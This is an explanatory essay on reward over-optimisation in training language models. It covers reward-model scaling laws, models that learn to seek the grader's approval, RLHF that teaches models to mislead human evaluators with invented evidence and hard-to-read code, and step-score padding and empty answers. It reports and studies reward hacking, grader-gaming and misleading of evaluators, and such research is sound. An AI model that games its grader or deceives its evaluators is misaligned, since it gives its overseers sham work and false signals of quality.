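The guarantee also applies only in the limit, and expected V can fall before that limit is reached. The exploit from the table illustrates this, although it breaks the independence assumption. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(S/β) and rescales. With β = 2, exploits make up 10% of what the agent produces and expected V is 0.34. With β = 1, they make up 89% and expected V is −0.78. Ordinary outputs become more common than exploits again only when the penalty is very weak. At β = 0.1, the optimal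 policy produces outputs with scores near 20 and V near 10, which is ten standard deviations above the original agent's average. No training run would find these outputs, because the original agent would in effect never produce one.

Independence is the assumption least likely to hold for a learned evaluator, and Kwa and colleagues show that dropping it can remove the guarantee even when the evaluator is right on average at every level of quality. In their counterexample, V is normal with variance 1. The evaluator makes no error on very good or very bad work, but for work with V between −1 and 1 its error is normal with variance 4. Nearly all of the highest scores then go to middling work with a large positive error. Among attempts scoring 6 or more, expected V is only about 0.4. As the threshold rises, expected V tends to 1, not to 0 as they state, because the better middling attempts need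 a slightly smaller error to reach it. Their point still holds, since expected V levels off instead of continuing to grow with the score.

Selection by a threshold gives a similar division between light and heavy tails. If the system accepts any attempt scoring above t, and E is independent of V with a sufficiently heavier tail, then the expected V of accepted attempts may rise at first as t increases, but it eventually returns to its ordinary average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the outcome is determined by the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. It calls Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. The heavy-tailed result of Kwa and colleagues is weak in this sense, while the exploit with V = −1 is strong.

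To find out which kind of tail real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. The clearest test used 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model, and Starling's scores for these texts looked roughly normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for token sequences with high scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise a policy's average score by about 0.02 points while adding about 13 to its KL divergence.

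This suggests light tails, but earlier experiments with reward models found that true quality falls under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent in practice, so the features that earn undeserved reward also make the text worse. They allow for other explanations, including that a better search would find heavy tails. For an evaluator that returns a number between 0 and 1, the tail can't be heavy in the strict sense, so dependence between error and progress is the more pressing concern.

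### Angles and walls

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall of true performance without assuming anything about how errors are distributed. Their account applies to environments with a finite number of situations and actions. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later visits counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so there is one direction in this space in which true performance rises fastest and another in which the proxy score rises fastest. The angle between these directions, θ, measures how much the two rewards disagree.

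Frequencies can't be negative, and an agent can reach some situations only by passing through others. These constraints limit the possible points to a polytope, a region with flat walls and sharp corners.

Optimisation starts inside the region and moves in the direction of the proxy. If the angle θ between the proxy and true directions is less than 90°, true performance rises too. At 30°, each unit of movement raises the proxy by 1 and true performance by cos 30°, or 0.87. Eventually the policy reaches the region's boundary and moves along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy. If that direction is 75° from the proxy direction, each unit of movement raises the proxy by only 0.26. The true direction may lie a further 30° away, at 105° from the direction of movement, and then true performance falls by 0.26 per unit.

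A repair agent might run out of easy ways to improve both its score and its patches. Early in training, it can replace careless edits with tested ones, which raises the score and improves the patch. Once it tests every edit, it may be able to raise the score further only by spending less effort on testing and more on presenting the log.

As long as the angle between the latest step and the proxy, plus θ, is below 90°, the step must improve true performance. Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule, which prevented every fall in true performance in their simulated environments. But stopping early also lost between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule is based on the worst case. In the example above, the true direction could equally lie on the near side of the proxy, only 45° from the wall. Sliding along the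 wall would then have raised true performance by 0.71 per unit, but the rule would still have stopped the agent.

The developer also has to know a bound on the angle θ. For a learned evaluator, this would mean knowing in advance how wrong it can be across all the situations the agent might reach. A language-model agent can reach far too many situations for anyone to compute θ.

### From chance exploits to aiming at the grader

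In best-of-n, an exploit wins only if the agent happens to produce it. In reinforcement learning, the agent also discovers exploits by chance at first, but it applies what it learns from them to other tasks. A repair agent might learn a separate trick for each kind of bug, or it might learn to work out what the grader checks and supply that, which raises its score on every kind. In the second case, it would be searching for work with a large E.

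*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model does what its developers want as long as the grader rewards that. When the grader rewards good work, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one trying to do good work, which makes reward-seeking difficult to detect.

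The researchers changed what a model believed about the grader and tested whether its behaviour changed too. They continued training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides, that described the grader's preference as a fact. They did this rather than state the preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. The documents left out how AI models responded to the preference, so that the model could not simply imitate an example.

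Teaching a belief about the grader alone gives an ambiguous result. If a model learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style and adopts it, the model may have inferred that users like the style too. So Højmark and colleagues trained two copies with opposite beliefs. One learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. Write R for the share of programs that use comprehensions. The measure is then

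R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions),

and a positive value means that the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons they converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate already close to 0 or 100% has little room to move.

The first test of the method used three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure favoured the correct party each time.

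They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions on average sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, though the trend was stronger on some sets than on others. Preferences changed comparatively little in comparisons that did not involve the grader, so the shift does not look like a general increase in sensitivity to the documents.

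In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewards task completion and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. It did so 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers task completion. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken the promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents did not make it less honest. But its honesty had come to depend heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

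Training on exploits seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preference. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, the average shift towards that preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

On tasks designed to elicit reasoning about the grader, the early and late versions of o3 reasoned about it explicitly in 30 to 32% of transcripts. In one hand-picked example, the user asked for an odd number, but metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model chose to satisfy the grader. Reading a model's written reasoning does not catch every case. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompt did not mention grading and the model did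 not write about it.

These results come mostly from coding tasks and from one company's models. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one party. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce measurable reward-seeking, and the kind of training matters.

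Varied training tasks may favour working out what the grader checks over learning tricks specific to one kind of task. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts in training and is rewarded for each success. If all the attempts involve one kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind can earn reward 10,000 times. If they are split equally among 100 kinds, each such trick can earn reward only 100 times, while working out what the grader checks can still earn it on all 10,000. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to reach a similar hypothesis, that sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end even if it is very rare at the start.

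*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) offers a way to test arguments of this kind. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups.

Developers normally add varied tasks to stop an agent from relying on tricks, so it would be a problem if varied training favoured reward-seeking. More variety does expose a trick that works only on calendar bugs. But an agent that correctly predicts what each grader will reward also scores well on the new tasks, and Højmark and colleagues point out that training then cannot penalise the strategy behind its answers.

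## What experiments on reward models found

The theory explains why true quality can fall while a score rises, but not how much optimisation it takes for that to happen. Researchers have measured this most closely with reward models, which usually score a chatbot's finished answer rather than its progress through a task. Like a progress evaluator, a reward model estimates something that developers can't easily measure.

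### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same request. A person picks the better answer, and training raises its score relative to the other's. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this method at OpenAI for summaries of Reddit posts and collected about 65,000 comparisons. Their reward model was a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number for each summary.

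If the chosen summary scores r₁ and the other r₂, the model's predicted probability of that choice is

σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The training loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other summary, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have changed the scores more. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to all of them would not change it.

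When developers then train a policy with these scores as the reward, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues used RLHF with a KL penalty to train a summarisation model. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. But as the researchers optimised harder against a fixed reward model, people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell.

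### A large model in place of people

Each point on a curve like this requires many human judgements. To avoid collecting these, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the researchers marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way and held back a tenth for testing.

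They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these comparisons, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised the policy against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation never used. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates the fact that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

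One of the test questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a garbled sentence about a tornado, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 answers, it picked a description of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single question vary erratically, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

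### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n, this is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms. They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that the average gold score, set to zero for the original policy, followed

- d(a − b d) for best-of-n
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

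The constants a and b are positive and depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises, and b sets how strongly it is pulled back down.

For best-of-n, the derivative of the gold score is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). It falls back to zero at twice that distance, d = a/b. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b log d − b, so the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b times that distance. It falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

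With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 and about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Choosing from 400 times as many answers as at the peak loses a third of the gain, and choosing from about 24 million would lose all of it.

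With a = 0.45 and b = 0.15 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.11, when the KL divergence is about 55. At a divergence of 4, where best-of-n peaks, the gold score is 0.69. These values are invented, but they reproduce a pattern in the real results. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it, and its peak was somewhat higher. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

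Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Neither formula describes the proxy score well, so a developer who sees only that score can't use them to tell when the peak has passed.

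### What changed the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, a stayed nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while b fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in b affect the peak strongly because b appears in an exponent. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.15 to 0.125 raises the peak from 1.11 to 1.68 and moves it from a divergence of 55 to about 180.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000, below which proxies of every size were little better than guessing. Repeating the same comparisons did not make up for having too few. A proxy that guesses has a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the average loss on held-out data to 0.686, and training four times on the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

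Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Their gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner. This comparison covers only two sizes.

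At a given divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Policies trained with different penalties all followed the same gold-score curve, and a stronger penalty only made them stop earlier along it, as ending training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert instead writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence, but cites no measurement. Even if Gao and colleagues are right, a penalty is useful if it happens to stop training near the peak gold score.

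Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. They considered their models too weak to game the proxy deliberately and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that could. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested is much closer to that kind of model, because its behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. The constants measured in 2022 are therefore a poor guide to current agents.

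### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Wahi describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of best-of-n and similar methods. In that analysis, true reward may rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

The rise and fall can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It uses the same loss as a reward model, but scores an answer as β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the trained policy and the reference, which Oh and colleagues later used as a measure of progress. The value of β controls how far the policy may move from the reference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained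 models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They measured how often the summaries beat those in the dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. When the constraint was loose, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the training data. The smallest model's win rate fell almost immediately, while the largest model's fell little or not at all under IPO. Correcting for summary length did not remove the problem, so a preference for long summaries cannot be the whole explanation.

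The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape they had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the results give no reason to prefer either. GPT-4 also has its own biases as a judge, which make it a weaker stand-in for true quality than human readers would be.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons not fully determining the policy. Suppose a policy can give three answers, and the data contain two comparisons: one person preferred the first answer to the second, and another had the opposite preference. If the reference policy gives these two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The loss is the same whether they get 50% each or almost nothing each, with nearly all the probability on the third answer, which nobody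 has judged. In a small simulated environment with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

### Separate budgets for divergence and data

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat it as a budget of its own, alongside the budget for KL divergence. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. For a policy with a divergence budget K and M comparisons, the average gain in true reward can't exceed either

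s √(2K) or s √(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given request.

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the request. The data contain no information about other answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the suitable ones it has data on. The largest of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

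If s = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, the data limit the gain to 3.90. A divergence budget of 2 limits it further, to 2.0, so collecting more comparisons would not help. With a budget of 10, the divergence limit rises to 4.47, so the data limit applies instead. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the data limit only to 4.45. These are upper bounds on the gain, and the theorem alone does not imply that true reward falls when K is too large for the data.

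Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on different numbers of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, selected answers by best-of-n, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A line in log M fit about as well, at 99.0%, while a line in M explained only 57.1%. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies.

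Because the curve is so flat, further improvement takes much more data. If the curve continued to hold beyond the range Aouad and colleagues tested, improving again by as much as they did between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require about 1.2 billion. They used the gold score to find each peak, and a developer doesn't have that score. They did not train any policies by reinforcement learning, although they got similar results when they reweighted sampled answers to imitate it. They have not yet tested the formula on human preferences.

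### What a gold model leaves out

These experiments define the gold score as the goal, so they measure the harm caused by differences between the proxy and the gold model. They work well for comparisons, such as testing whether a larger proxy delays the decline when everything else is equal. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out a second source of over-optimisation, the difference between the labels and what people want.

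On one riddle, the gold model scored "a pothole" at 0.55 and "a sponge", the usual answer, at 0.48. A policy that switched from the sponge to the pothole would have appeared to improve.

Comparing the two models also cannot reveal errors they share. The gold model in the 2022 experiments was trained on human choices, so it might well give a high score to a style that misleads people. If the proxy has the same weakness, the gold score will keep rising while the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues list such correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not apply in real settings.

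In a related experiment, described by Lambert, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of real human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one model and measured it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This method reveals errors specific to one half of the data, but not a bias shared by the people who supplied both halves.

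### Testing with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked directly for the second source of over-optimisation. They used tasks with known answers so they could compare the training reward, human evaluators' verdicts and actual correctness.

In the first task, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately against two reward models, one built from human judgements of such arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences. In the second task, a model wrote short programs and earned a reward if they passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

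The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could write tests and run the code. The judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

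| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

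Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not simply trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness rose and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

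Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the question task. The code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the story. Training could therefore do little to make the answers more accurate, but it could make the arguments sound better. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

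They then repeated the training for the general reward model, giving both models the full stories and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they went back to the shortened stories and kept the newer model, accuracy did not fall, but it stayed near chance. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team regarded the reward model's limited information as part of the design, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the full text either. But those judges had other aids for checking the arguments.

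The question task is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it shows what can happen when an evaluator lacks the information to check a claim. An evaluator that reads a repair log without running the program has a milder form of the same problem.

The result for programs is less affected, but some doubt remains. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense, hard-to-read programs that misled evaluators. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human evaluations.

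## Scoring each step: adding up scores and paying for changes

The reward models in the previous experiments mostly gave one score to a finished answer. A progress evaluator can return a score after every step, so developers who use it to train an agent have to decide how to combine the scores into a reward. The simplest way is to add them up. The agent then gets feedback on each step, but it can also increase its reward just by taking more steps.

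### Padding

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested summed scores on mathematics. They trained the language model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and measured its accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. In one run, the model received 5 points for a correct final answer and nothing for its steps. In another, it also received a score between 0 and 1 for each step from a process reward model. The process reward model had been trained on yes-or-no labels made by hard estimation, with 8 continuations per step.

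| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer | 30.58% |
| Correct answer, plus one learned score for the whole solution | 30.57% |
| Correct answer, plus summed step scores | 11.16% |

The last figure is from after the first of five passes through the training data, and accuracy fell after that. Rescaling the step scores by a standard method only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.66% after the second pass and 12.36% after the fifth.

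One of the model's solutions, to a problem asking for the tenth term of a sequence, shows what it had learned. The first five steps were short but relevant, such as "Find known numbers", and scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Many more steps followed, and the later ones were a single word or an emoji. "Step ready." scored 0.12 and "Step nothing." scored 0.13. The total reward was 146.42, and the first five steps contributed 4.78 of it.

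The process reward model rated the empty steps far below the real ones, but any score above zero adds to the total. At 0.13 each, 39 empty steps add more than a correct answer does. Even a perfect evaluator would not solve this. If each score is the true chance of reaching the right answer, a solution that stays at 0.9 totals 4.5 over 5 steps and 45 over 50 steps, although the longer version is no more likely to be right.

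Neither a fixed penalty per step nor averaging the step scores reliably stops padding from raising the reward. Gao, Xu and colleagues tested both by padding correct solutions in several ways and comparing the rewards. With a fixed penalty, repeating a middle step or adding nonsense such as "Step done." could still raise the reward. With averaging, repeating the final sentence often enough raised it. For example, if three steps score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the average is 0.88, and repeating the last step ten more times raises it to 0.93. Their remedies, Clip and Delta, limit how much the step scores can add in total.

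### Planning without solving

A model can also exploit a sum without padding. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on mathematical solutions in which people had judged each step. Its scores could be negative, so the model being scored could raise its total by avoiding steps that were likely to go wrong.

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards, because the step may have helped to produce them. The table applies this rule to a solution from the paper's training run, where the problem was to rotate a complex number around a point. The last column uses the paper's proposed rule, which credits each step with the minimum of those rewards instead of their sum.

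| Step | Type | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
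| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

With the sum, training makes the three planning steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including steps 4 and 6, which had good scores. The model then learns to stop after planning. For a trigonometry problem, it wrote seven steps about which identities to use. The last step was to add the results and obtain the final value, but the response contained no results.

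Training with the sum collapsed at about the 25th update. By the 80th, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 before training to around 30. A run that also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems collapsed at the same point.

### Taking the minimum

Developers who use step scores to choose among finished solutions often judge each solution by its worst step. Cheng and colleagues' PURE method applies this practice to training. Every step up to and including the worst receives the minimum score as credit, and later steps receive nothing. In the example, step 7 is the worst, so training makes the first seven steps less likely. An extra step can't raise the minimum, which removes the direct reward for padding.

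To fit this rule into ordinary training software, they replaced each score r with a weighted version,

r\* = r × e^(−r/T) / (sum of e^(−r/T) over all steps),

and then added up the results as usual. When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the sum is close to the minimum. They used T = 0.1.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model on about 8,000 problems. With the evaluator as the only source of reward, the minimum rule raised the average benchmark score from 39.5 to 49.3. Training only with a reward for correct answers raised it to 48.3, but took about three times as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. Combining the evaluator with known answers for a tenth of the problems gave 53.3. Almost all of that lead came from one benchmark, AMC23. On the other four, the three methods averaged between 45.3 and 46.0. The evidence that the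 minimum rule makes step scores usable is therefore stronger than the evidence that the combination produces a stronger model.

The minimum rule delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. After about 270 updates with the evaluator alone, the evaluator's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The evaluator scored each step without the steps that followed, so its score could not reflect that a harmless opening was the whole answer. Taking the minimum does not help, because a response with one inoffensive step contains no bad step. The same failure occurred in every run that relied on the evaluator alone. Using known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable for longer.

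The evaluator also depended on the software dividing each response into steps at blank lines, and the model learned to exploit this rule. In one version of the training calculation, responses with more steps lost more points, and the model stopped leaving blank lines. It wrote one geometry solution as a single step and gave √545 for a length whose correct value was 30. The evaluator therefore could not score the mistake separately from the sound reasoning around it.

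Padding can also return through the reward for correct answers. In a run that combined both rewards and doubled the weight of the step scores, some long and highly repetitive responses ended with the right answer, and the answer checker accepted them. Training collapsed within five updates after these responses appeared. Cheng and colleagues tried using software to detect repeated text and giving such responses no reward for correctness. This helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in slightly different words.

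### Crediting the work before the first mistake

In *CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second language model, the teacher, reads each failed solution and marks the first mistake instead of scoring every step. The part before the mistake receives more credit than the part after it, and a setting called λ controls how much more. At λ = 1, the correct part of a failed solution earns as much credit as a correct solution, and at λ = 0 it receives neither a penalty for the failure nor a bonus.

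The researchers compared these settings on four mathematics benchmarks, using a student model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 61.68% | 1,279 |
| First-mistake credit, λ = 0 | 65.66% | 1,506 |
| First-mistake credit, λ = 0.5 | 64.67% | 1,481 |
| First-mistake credit, λ = 1 | 63.98% | 1,959 |

All three settings did better than rewarding correct answers alone, but λ = 1 produced the longest responses and the smallest improvement. Han and colleagues attribute this to the bonus for the correct part, which encourages the model to prolong the safe early reasoning before it attempts anything difficult. They show that when λ = 0, the model gains nothing by padding that part.

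They also had to treat any response that reached the length limit as wrong from its first word. Otherwise, a response that kept going without a definite mistake could have received credit for its whole length.

### Paying for changes

A developer can also reward the change in the score. A step that raises it from 0.3 to 0.6 then earns 0.3, and a step that leaves it at 0.6 earns nothing. This works only if steps that lower the score earn negative reward.

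In an early example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. On each lap it earned a reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) give a similar example, in which a football robot's rewards for getting the ball outweigh the reward for scoring goals.

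A repair agent could cycle in the same way by making a useful edit, undoing it and making it again. Suppose the evaluator returns 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. The changes are +0.3, −0.3 and +0.3, which add up to 0.3. If the developer counts losses as zero, the total is 0.6. The table shows what happens as the cycle continues.

| Times the agent reaches 0.6 | Sum of scores | Sum of changes | Sum of changes with losses ignored |
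|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 0.3 | 30.0 |

The sum of changes stays at 0.3 because the intermediate scores cancel. Write Φ₀ for the first score and Φ_T for the score after T steps. Then

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀.

This is a telescoping sum: each score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. The total depends only on where the agent starts and finishes, and neither loops nor padding can add to it. In the solution to the sequence problem, moving from a real step that scored 0.93 to an empty one that scored 0.13 would have lowered the model's total by 0.80.

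### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to a task to help an agent learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when a developer can do this without changing which policy is best. They begin with a potential, Φ(s), which is a function that assigns a number to each situation s. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the extra reward

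F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent waits for it. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 when it comes one step later and 0.81 when it comes two steps later.

With this discounting, the extra rewards over T steps add up to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each intermediate potential again cancels. If the potential is zero when the task ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the task never ends and the potential is bounded, since γ^T then shrinks to zero when γ is below 1. The agent can't influence the situation it starts in, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

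This applies even if Φ is badly wrong. An evaluator that overrates confident summaries may mislead the agent for a while and slow its learning, but it can't make writing them the best policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that if the extra reward does not have this form, it changes the best policy in some task, so a developer who uses another form needs to know more about the task to be safe.

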